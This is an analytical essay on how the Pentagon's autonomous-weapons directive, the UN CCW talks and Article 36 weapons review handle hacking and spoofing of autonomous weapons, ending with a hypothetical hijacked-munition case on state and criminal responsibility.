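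A GAO survey published in October 2026 suggests that some projects may not be ready for the directive's requirements. GAO questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included weapons and other tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and KJZZ's coverage of the survey does not include how many were autonomous weapons. But any project subject to the senior review must have a monitoring regime before it can be fielded. The office that helps teach the responsible AI principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

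Congress has legislated more on AI security in general than on autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, which must cover threats such as tampering with models, and to develop a framework of security standards for AI suppliers. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that this provision appeared only in the Senate's bill. If it became law, a command set up to expand the use of these weapons would also help to test them, so DOT&E's independence would matter more.

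### The British rules

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, covers AI throughout the armed forces, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", citing version 1.1 of November 2024. A related British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. Under the American standard, a commander can arguably exercise judgement before launch by choosing the search area and the time limit. "Oversight" suggests that someone also watches the weapon while it operates, which is difficult without a communications link. But the word "appropriate" allows exceptions in both countries.

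### Is the review worth the delay?

Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, holds that the directive requires things any sound weapon should have. Most of the criteria fit this view. A commander would want any guided missile to hit its intended target, resist tampering and come with trained operators. On this view, the review adds little work for a good programme and catches a bad one. Yet GAO's testers found default passwords in major weapons, so the Pentagon can't assume that developers follow even basic practice. That supports writing the requirements down, but it also suggests that written requirements may not be enough.

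Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls the directive inadequate. The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", it binds only one country's defence department, and the officials who apply it can have it waived without public notice. For hacking, the most serious weakness is the lack of any outside check, because nobody beyond the Pentagon can tell whether "sufficient confidence" meant a year of test attacks or a week. A treaty would make weapons harder to hack only if it included security requirements. A ban on a class of weapons would remove the problem for that class if states obeyed it.

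Advocates of faster fielding argue that reviews do more harm than they prevent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth said "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which emphasises rapid production, scale and low cost and does not mention security. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

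Hegseth had put the argument into practice two days earlier, in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials must issue interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum does not amend Directive 3000.09, and many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, but it shows what a faster process for other autonomous weapons might look like.

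Under the directive, when one service or agency has cleared a component or accepted a test result, others facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up their own approvals. This avoids needless repetition, but it can also leave weapons open to hacking, because a second team might have found a vulnerability the first one missed. If every service relies on the same incomplete test, one vulnerability can spread through all their fleets.

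Both sides are making a comparison that can be written down. Let *q* be the chance that a weapon has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that the review finds it and gets it repaired, and *H* the harm the flaw would otherwise cause. Let *T* be the delay in months and *C* the monthly harm from not having the weapon. The review is worth its delay if

*qdH* > *TC*

With invented numbers, take *q* = 20%, *H* = 200 casualties and *C* = 3 casualties a month:

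| Review | *d* | *T* | Casualties prevented | Casualties from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, after development | 50% | 6 months | 20 | 18 |
| Quick and shallow | 10% | 1 month | 4 | 3 |
| Thorough, mostly during development | 50% | 1 month | 20 | 3 |

The benefits of both the slow review and the shallow one barely outweigh their drawbacks here. Most of the gain comes from testing early enough that the final approval adds little delay. The real values of *d* and *T* are unknown because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews, so neither side can show that its estimate is right. The case for speed is strongest where troops are dying for lack of a weapon and a failure would harm few people, and weakest for a large fleet with a shared flaw, because *H* is then high.

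In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the new command's founders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale." Exercises do not count as fielding under the 2023 directive, but operational use does, even for a prototype. An autonomous prototype that is not exempt would therefore need both approvals, or a waiver, before it went into combat.

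Combat is a good test of range, reliability and resistance to the jamming already in use, but a poor way to find hidden flaws, because an enemy who knows of them may wait to exploit them until the weapon is in service in large numbers.

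## The UN talks: a cyber-security principle agreed in 2019 and its fate

The American directive and the British standard each bind one country. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019 the convention's member states agreed that those who develop or acquire such weapons should consider protecting them against hacking. The working draft of a possible agreement in 2025 did not mention protection against hacking.

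### How the convention makes decisions

States adopted the convention in 1980 to ban or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons they cover. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it.

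In 2016 the members decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group drafts text and makes recommendations but cannot make law. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so it could discuss what an agreement should contain without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

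Both the group and the full conference of members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state formally objects. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress, in the organization's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Even a sentence that nearly every state accepts can be blocked. For example, if each of the 128 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, it would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99<sup>128</sup>), though real objections are not independent.

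The rule also gives states that oppose new restrictions a reason to stay in the talks, because they can block any proposal. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the convention was the best place to discuss these weapons and that other forums would be counterproductive, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

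### What principle (f) asks

In November 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles that the expert group had drawn up. Principle (f) applies when someone develops or acquires a new weapon based on emerging technologies in this area. It lists four things that "should be considered":

- physical protection of the weapon;
- "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)";
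- the danger that terrorist groups acquire it;
- the risk of proliferation.

The word "should" makes the principle a recommendation, and "considered" means a state can follow it without securing the weapon. For example, a state could study the threat of spoofing, buy an unprotected receiver because it was cheaper, and still have followed the principle. American officials had considered the risk of sending Predator video unencrypted, yet left it unencrypted for years.

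The principle does not specify who should consider cyber-security. States endorsed it, so it presumably applies to states, but contractors write much of a weapon's code. A contractor would have to act on the principle only if its government put a security requirement in the contract, and the Pentagon had often failed to do so in the cases GAO examined.

The principle also leaves its key terms undefined. It does not mention jamming, although the word "including" leaves the list of safeguards open. A printed pattern that fools a recognition model might count as "data spoofing" because the model receives misleading data, or it might not, because the camera records the scene accurately. It is also unclear whether poisoned training data and compromised suppliers count. The principle does not define which safeguards are "appropriate" for a cheap single-use drone and which for a large armed aircraft.

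Another gap is that the principle applies only while a state is developing or acquiring new weapons. It does not call for states to look for flaws in weapons already in service or to test later updates. It also contains no duty to report, so outsiders can't tell which states have followed it.

Even so, the principle makes it harder for a government to argue after an attack that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because every member accepted in writing that hacking should be considered when weapons are designed.

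### An early complaint about the lack of debate

van de Pol (2021), in *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, argued that debate about the cyber-security of autonomous weapons was missing. It called the 2019 principles a start, but held that nobody could apply principle (f) without a better understanding of what needed regulating. A weapon is often a collection of systems that can each work alone, so a single rule may not suit all its parts.

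The thesis warned that states competing for autonomous weapons might acquire them before having policies to secure them. It proposed that states and companies agree on security standards, with common definitions, transparency and a way to ensure compliance. The title refers to a form of regulation in which organisations either follow a standard or explain why they have not. Applied to principle (f), this would at least require a government to explain why it was fielding an unprotected weapon.

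The thesis is limited evidence of how states treated the principle. Van de Pol relied on published literature and seven interviews with cyber-security experts, a data specialist and policy advisers. The claim that debate was missing draws on a survey by Jahan and colleagues, which concluded that the cyber-security of autonomous systems was at a very early stage. These sources do not show what governments did in their own weapons programmes, where much of the work is secret.

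### Security in the draft elements

The members had meant the 2019 principles to feed into a wider framework for these weapons. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December, the words hacking, spoofing and cyber-security do not appear. The draft recommends testing, including realistic simulations, and legal reviews of new weapons and of major changes to how they select targets. Some of its other measures come close to security but leave gaps:

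- States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention". An intruder is also human, so this does not clearly cover an enemy who changes them.
- States should prevent "unintended bias", including bias in data sets. Someone who poisons training data does so on purpose.
- States should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself. Jamming can block an order to deactivate but not a built-in timer, yet the draft accepts either.
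- States should limit the weapon to a defined perimeter. False satellite signals can defeat this limit, as they can defeat a geofence.

All four limits depend on software, data or signals that an enemy may be able to corrupt. The draft's other safeguards therefore need security to work, even though the draft does not list it as a condition.

The group revised the text in June 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described that draft. Paragraph 39(c) of the draft now required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which had appeared in December. Testing was to cover "realistic and variable operational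 environments".

The ICRC considered the draft strong enough to start treaty negotiations but asked for two additions, neither about hacking. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other was a limit from earlier drafts that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A weapon allowed to attack the bus while it carries soldiers might still attack it afterwards. The limit would reduce that danger while the owner controls the weapon, but an enemy who could alter the target list could also remove the limit.

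### The last week of talks

The expert group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Delegates argued at length over how reliable a weapon had to be under paragraph 39(c), then numbered 40(c), according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the paragraph set. Australia also supported a qualifier and said that the terms had separate technical meanings. Ukraine wanted to keep predictability and reliability, arguing that any responsible commander would want them and that the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense".

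Britain's delegate had doubts about the word "traceable", which she said technically refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic of its decisions. She did not object to keeping the idea but thought that "explainability" alone would be clearer. The two serve different purposes in security. If a model labelled a bus as a tank because of a mark on the bus's roof, an explanation might reveal the cause, and a record of where the data came from could help investigators find out who had trained the model to make that error.

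On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the UN transcript of that morning's meeting, he said some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of international humanitarian law, or as having a shared meaning. He had kept the paragraph and added clarifications because many other delegations valued it. The United States said the main remaining task was to ensure that the text stated legal principles accurately and clearly marked anything that was not a legal principle. Russia wanted further "fine-tuning". Neither country mentioned paragraph 39 in these first reactions.

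The group adopted its report by consensus, formally on 4 September, though the talks ran into the early hours of the next day after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. It says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not specify who asked for which deletion. Austria later complained that a few delegations brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

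Wording on cyber-security does not seem to have returned. Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's presentation of the report to the preparatory meeting mentions any. But both are summaries and could have omitted a clause, and the chair referred to a "broad range of risk mitigation measures" without listing them.

The reason for leaving out cyber-security is also unclear. The objections that the chair described concerned the legal status of the terms in paragraph 39, and they do not establish why the group finally deleted those terms. Nobody mentioned hacking in the meeting on the morning of 3 September, but this does not show that any state opposed a security clause. Delegations may have thought that other provisions covered hacking, that principle (f) was enough, or that other disputes were more urgent.

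The 2019 principles remained a reference point. Britain cited principle (e) as a model when the group discussed legal reviews, and the group's mandate required it to build on its earlier conclusions. A state could therefore still invoke principle (f), though that principle only recommends considering cyber-security.

Two statements on the last day also affect security. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A drone whose owner has switched off its autonomous mode would therefore seem to count, which makes sense for security because an intruder might switch the mode back on. Turkey put on record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. On that reading, the report would give outsiders no right to inspect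 the code or data, where they might find a backdoor.

### Does reliability include resistance to attack?

The drafts of July and early September did not use the word "hacking", but they would still have protected against it if the duty to make weapons reliable covered it. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated time. Whether the duty covered hacking therefore depends on whether those conditions include an enemy trying to interfere.

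Let *r*₀ be the chance that a weapon works correctly when nobody attacks its software or signals, *r*₁ the chance that it works correctly under such an attack, and *h* the share of missions on which an attack occurs. Its overall reliability is

*r* = (1 − *h*)*r*₀ + *hr*₁

If, to use invented numbers, *r*₀ = 99% and *r*₁ = 20%, a government that tested the weapon without attacks could report 99% reliability in good faith. The same weapon would be 98.2% reliable if an enemy attacked 1% of missions, and 59.5% reliable if the enemy attacked half of them.

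The government also cannot estimate *h* once and treat it as fixed, as it might with the chance of rain, because an enemy who discovers that *r*₁ is low has a reason to attack more often. A rule meant to cover hacking would have to set a standard for *r*₁ itself and describe the attacks that testers should use to measure it.

The best argument for reading security into the July draft is its demand for tests in realistic and variable environments. Jamming and spoofing are everyday conditions in Ukraine, so a test without them would not be realistic there. Ukraine's delegate argued that simulations must reproduce the actual conditions of use. But this reasoning works better for attacks that are already common than for a hidden flaw that an enemy finds by taking apart a captured drone, because a simulation of known conditions would not include an attack on that flaw.

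Predictability offers even less protection. A drone that predictably executes every correctly formatted command will also execute a forged one. The TrackingPoint rifle applied an absurd bullet weight exactly as its software was designed to do. Commanders still need predictable weapons, but they also need a way to stop an enemy from exploiting that predictability, for example through what Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

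A duty of human control implies more about security than a duty of reliability does. In the December draft, states were asked to ensure that "those responsible for their use" could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. If an enemy takes over a drone, the people responsible for it no longer control its effects, however reliably it flies. A state that knows its control link accepts forged commands would struggle to claim that it has ensured control. Human Rights Watch reports that human control and judgement are still treated as necessary for compliance with the law in the final text, so this argument still applies after the September deletions.

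An enemy can capture and misuse almost any weapon, including an ordinary rifle, and nobody concludes that its first owner lacked control when using it. The duty to harden weapons against hacking must therefore depend on how likely a takeover is and how much harm would follow, but the drafts set no threshold for either. States also disagree about what control requires. Turkey said the text should not be read as demanding constant, direct control at every phase, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. An explicit clause on hacking would at least establish that the duty covers enemy interference.

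### The November mandate

Campaigners hoped that the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, would move from the expert group's text to treaty negotiations. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 members, which is a majority, but the convention decides by consensus.

The conference closed early on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. It may recommend a binding protocol, but the members would have to agree to one by consensus.

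The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. In September, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* had described the American and Russian preference for national guidelines, and both countries still opposed binding rules in November.

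States' positions during the autumn differed as follows:

| State or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough; no new bans or restrictions; further talks in the expert group |
| United States | National guidelines instead of binding international rules; flexibility on human judgement |
| Turkey | The September text should not be a step towards a binding instrument |
| China | Rules should continue to develop within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to all |
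| Britain | A new mandate that builds on the September report and keeps broad support |
| France | The September text is an acceptable basis that later work can refine |
| Switzerland | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others; the text of 3 September was already a minimum |
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol now; another mandate for discussion alone would solve nothing |
| ICRC | A binding treaty that bans unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons and restricts the rest |

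These positions concern the legal form and general content of an agreement, so they do not show how each state would vote on a clause about hacking. The United States resists binding international rules, but its own directive already requires developers to guard against hacking, jamming and spoofing. A UN clause with similar wording would add little to what the Pentagon already requires. A binding treaty could also omit security, as the ICRC's proposed additions would have done.

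Secrecy would be a harder obstacle. A government that published the results of its test attacks would show enemies where to look for weaknesses, and states that won't share source code are unlikely to share those results. They could more easily share methods, such as how long to give a red team and how much to tell it about the weapon. The December draft already encourages states to voluntarily exchange their practices on legal review, which Britain considered the particular value of that paragraph. An exchange on cyber tests could help states with little experience of them, though it would not show whether any state had applied the methods to its own weapons.

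## Legal review and state responsibility when a weapon can be hacked

The UN talks have so far produced no binding rule on hacking, so the legal duties of a state that fields a hackable weapon come from older law. Much of that law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and protects the victims of wars between states. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, and Articles 51 and 57 limit how commanders may use them, but none of the three mentions software.

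### Article 36 and the states it binds

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret.

The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces much of the organisation's 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons. Reviewers may find a weapon unlawful, ask for modifications, or approve it on conditions that go into the rules of engagement. They should also have the power to order tests, which could include an attack by a red team. A state that buys a weapon abroad must review it too, and can't rely on the manufacturer's or another government's opinion.

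More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not parties. They would have to conduct the same review only if another rule required it, such as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

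Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, doubts that customary law requires states to review weapons. Very wide membership of a treaty can count as evidence of custom, and a declaration of 1868 contained a duty to review weapons. But fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 estimate he cites, so many parties to the treaty probably ignore the duty. Among non-parties, only the United States and Israel are known to review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises the reviews without calling them obligatory.

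The ICRC guide, by contrast, says that the duty "arguably" applies to every state, because a state barred from using unlawful weapons has to find out which weapons are unlawful. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) likewise treats Article 36 as expressing the customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith.

Buchan prefers a different basis, Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state to respect international humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. He concludes that this obligation requires states to review a weapon before fielding it. The duty is narrower than Article 36 because it does not cover the earlier stages of study and development or other branches of international law. A state not bound by Article 36 could therefore delay its review until a munition was almost finished, when a flaw in the basic design would be expensive to correct.

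The United States also reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare. That could leave out equipment an enemy might attack first, such as a server that distributes software updates. Buchan would count sensors and software as part of the weapon system if they are critical to enabling an attack.

### Does the review cover hacking?

The narrow reading relies on the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol. As the ICRC guide quotes it, a state has to consider a weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not "foresee or analyse all possible misuses". *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) describes the Australian review in similar terms. Article 36 also refers to the weapon's "employment", which most naturally means employment by the reviewing state. On this reading, a state does not have to review what a hijacker might do with its drone,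 just as it does not have to review what an enemy might do with a captured rifle.

The wider reading starts from the same commentary, under which states need not analyse misuse because "almost any weapon can be misused". That reasoning applies to a soldier who fires at civilians, but not to jamming or spoofing, where the owner is using the weapon as intended and the enemy is resisting, as enemies normally do. On a front like Ukraine's, interference is therefore part of the weapon's expected use.

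The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, supports this argument. It requires reviewers to be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances and manner of use", and those circumstances include an active enemy. It also lists hacking and spoofing among the dangers that make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. There is also evidence that states should expect flaws. Olejnik cites a Pentagon briefing, declassified in 2021, that disclosed cybersecurity risks in the B-2 bomber, a guided missile, a tactical radio and a missile warning system.

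This support has gaps. The ICRC paper does not mention hacking in its section on legal reviews, and its clearest requirements on tampering and spoofing apply to the commander at the time of an attack. The 2006 guide lists "counter-measures" among the things a review covers, but the phrase describes how a state will use its own weapon, so it may not refer to the enemy's countermeasures. The draft UN elements do not include hacking in their provision on reviews, though doing so could have settled the question.

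Buchan repeats the rule that reviewers need not consider misuse, but he also counts hacking among the problems of reviewing AI, along with an enemy altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. He expects technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is "explainable, predictable, and secure". The rule is consistent with his concern about hacking if "misuse" means wrongful use by the weapon's owner and "expected circumstances" include what the enemy will probably do.

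Article 36 is better read as covering spoofing, decoys and painted patterns, because the weapon stays in its owner's service throughout. If false signals move a munition's search area to the next town and it attacks a truck there, the reviewing state is still employing it. A known way of hijacking the weapon completely also belongs in the review, although it is harder to fit into Article 36 because the enemy chooses the target. The state still decides to launch a warhead that it knows an enemy can redirect, and reviewers have to assess whether a weapon's effects can be limited as the law requires.

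Reviewers cannot assess a flaw that nobody has found, so they can only limit the damage it could cause, for example with a smaller warhead or a shorter flight. How likely an attack must be to count as "expected" is also unsettled, and should depend on the enemy. An attack that takes a skilled team a year may be unlikely in a war against a militia but quite likely against a major power.

Considering hacking in a legal review would seldom lead to a ban, because Article 36 allows reviewers to approve a weapon for some circumstances and reject it for others. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but badly at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of conditions for using the weapon. For a munition vulnerable to spoofing, the checklist might set a minimum distance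 from towns while enemy transmitters are active.

His other suggestions work less well against hacking. One is to limit a doubtful system to stable and predictable environments, which are rare in war. Another is constant human control, but that requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam. It also requires a crew that notices the intrusion, and the operators in GAO's tests often did not notice.

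### A flaw that comes to light after approval

A red team might find a way into the munition a year after its approval, even though the munition itself has not changed. Buchan treats an existing weapon as "new" only after a material change, and rejects the continuous reviews that Australia's official guide and some scholars favour. Under that test, the discovery alone would probably not require another review. The ICRC guide, however, calls for one whenever new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after procurement. The ICRC's approach makes more sense for security, because the discovery shows that the first approval relied on a false assumption.

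Updates raise the opposite problem because they change the weapon. The ICRC paper requires a new review if a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this to retraining and software updates that alter a system's behaviour, because "the reviewed system is no longer the system in use". A patch that only fixes a vulnerability in the control link would not normally meet either test, so the need for a new review would not give states another reason to delay it. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also change after their first assessment.

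### What a commander who knows of the flaw must do

The state must review weapons, but Article 57 places duties directly on those who plan or decide on an attack. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

One flaw does not automatically put a munition in that category, because every weapon sometimes misses and the treaty sets no maximum error rate. The ICRC asks whether the user can understand and predict the weapon's effects in the circumstances of the attack, including the risk of tampering and how the weapon would react to spoofing. It compares this with precision-guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser to judge how spoofing or smoke would affect it. The ICRC calls launching an autonomous weapon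 without such knowledge "tantamount to blind firing".

A commander who knows of the flaw has to act on it. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, including in the choice of weapon. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A ten-minute repair is nearly always feasible. A six-week factory repair may not be when enemy tanks are approaching, but the commander could still use a different weapon, shorten the flawed weapon's search or keep that weapon away from towns. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. A self-deactivation feature is not a sufficient precaution by itself.

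It is unsettled whether commanders must count harm from a hijacking, and the answer can change which weapon they should choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy has a 2% chance of hijacking a munition through its link and would kill 30 civilians with it. The expected number of civilian deaths per mission might then be:

| Option | From errors and blast | From hijacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
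| Munition with its link on | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Same munition with its receiver off | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Piloted drone on a fibre-optic cable | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The munition with its link on is the most dangerous of the three options if the commander counts the risk of hijacking, although it looks safest if the commander ignores that risk.

The argument for ignoring civilian deaths caused by a hijacked weapon is that they result from the enemy's own crime and are not incidental to the commander's attack. But the ICRC includes all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct or indirect, and a commander who has read the red team's report can foresee a hijacking. Counting these deaths is most reasonable when choosing between weapons, where the precaution may be a small burden. It is harder to defend under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive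 compared with the military advantage. If these deaths counted, an enemy could make lawful attacks unlawful by threatening to hijack the weapons and kill civilians.

Commanders can act only on information reasonably available to them, and test reports are often classified. If a ministry hides a flaw from its commanders, the state is responsible for the failure. Commanders may still discover a flaw when the weapon is used. If one munition from a batch turns towards a town for no apparent reason, the duty to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks gives the commander strong grounds to hold back the rest until the cause is known.

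### A hijacked munition strikes a hospital

In this hypothetical case, State B has invaded State C, and State A is helping C defend itself. A launches loitering munitions from its own territory at B's tanks inside C. Four months earlier, A's red team had reported that the munition would accept a forged command. Repairing the flaw would have taken six weeks, but A fielded the munition unrepaired and told the commander about the flaw. An army cyber unit from B takes control of one munition and steers it into a hospital in a town C still holds, killing 30 people.

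The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and that the law attributes to it.

State B's responsibility is the simplest to judge. Under Article 4 of the Commission's text, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that this rule applies whether a human or a machine performed the act. B's unit chose the hospital as the target, so the attack is attributable to B even though the munition was A's.

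If the hijackers were a private group, C would have to show under Article 8 that they acted on B's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice set a demanding test of "effective control". Nayak and colleagues note that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, did not meet it.

B might still be responsible for failing to stop the group, under a rule from the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It reasoned that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this a duty of due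 diligence. B would breach this duty if it knew that hackers on its territory were hijacking munitions and did not take reasonable steps to stop them.

State A did not attack the hospital, because none of its organs chose that target or steered the munition towards it. But its decision to field and launch the munition probably breached the duty to take feasible precautions, since A had four months to make a six-week repair. If A's reviewers ignored the red team's report, A may also have breached Article 36. It could not easily plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control, because a state that has assumed the risk cannot use that defence.

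Whether A owes compensation for all 30 deaths is less certain. A could argue that B's crime was the real cause. The Commission's commentary weighs against this argument and cites *Corfu Channel*. In that case, Albania had only failed to warn of mines that someone else had laid, yet the court ordered it to pay the full compensation of about £844,000. C might therefore claim the whole loss from either state, though it could not collect twice. The comparison is imperfect, since Albania knew the mines were already in the water, whereas A knew only that an enemy might be able to hijack its munition. C's claim would be stronger if the red team had broken in within an afternoon than if it had needed months and the source code.

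Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons that would make a state responsible for harm from a system's "autonomous action within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". A similar clause for munitions would not make State A responsible here, because a hijacker was controlling the munition. A treaty would need a separate provision on failing to secure the weapon to cover this case.

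C would also have to prove who controlled the munition. B would probably deny the hijacking, and a state in A's position has a motive to blame hackers for its own mistakes. Without published evidence, the question could remain unresolved, as it has for the RQ-170. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns of inquiries that cannot establish who authorised an engagement, on what orders and with what data. If the munition sent a protected record of its commands before impact, A could show that it had not chosen the hospital, though the record might also reveal how long A had known of the flaw. In *Corfu Channel*, the court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory, but the evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

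### The commander and the programmer

Criminal liability depends on what a person intended and knew. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets the default rule. The accused must have meant to cause the result or have known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the *Lubanga* case (2014), the court's appeal judges interpreted the quoted phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so taking a serious risk is not enough.

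The officer in B's unit who picked the hospital as the target clearly meets this standard. If the officer sincerely believed the building was a barracks, the mistake could rule out a conviction, though B might still have breached its duty to verify the target.

A's commander aimed at tanks and knew of a small risk. At the 2% chance used in the earlier example, that risk is far below virtual certainty. Command responsibility does not make the commander liable either, because it covers crimes by forces under the commander's control, and the hijackers belonged to the enemy.

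A prosecutor might instead point to the whole campaign. If A planned 200 launches, each with an independent 2% chance of being hijacked, the chance of at least one hijacking would be about 98% (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>). But the war crime is intentionally directing an attack at a hospital. Planners of any long bombing campaign can be almost sure that some bombs will hit civilians by mistake, and that knowledge alone does not mean they intended to attack civilians.

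Some courts have applied a lower standard. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. A national court could follow that ruling, but the prosecution would still have to show that launching a munition at tanks was an attack on civilians. Military discipline or prosecution under a national negligence law is more realistic.

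The programmer who wrote the faulty code is even less likely to be criminally liable. An accidental error involves no intent, and even a programmer who noticed the flaw and kept quiet would not have been virtually certain that an enemy would exploit it to attack a hospital. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is generally liable only if they meant to make it easier to commit. A programmer who planted a backdoor so that B could kill civilians would meet that test. Civil law determines whether victims can sue the manufacturer.

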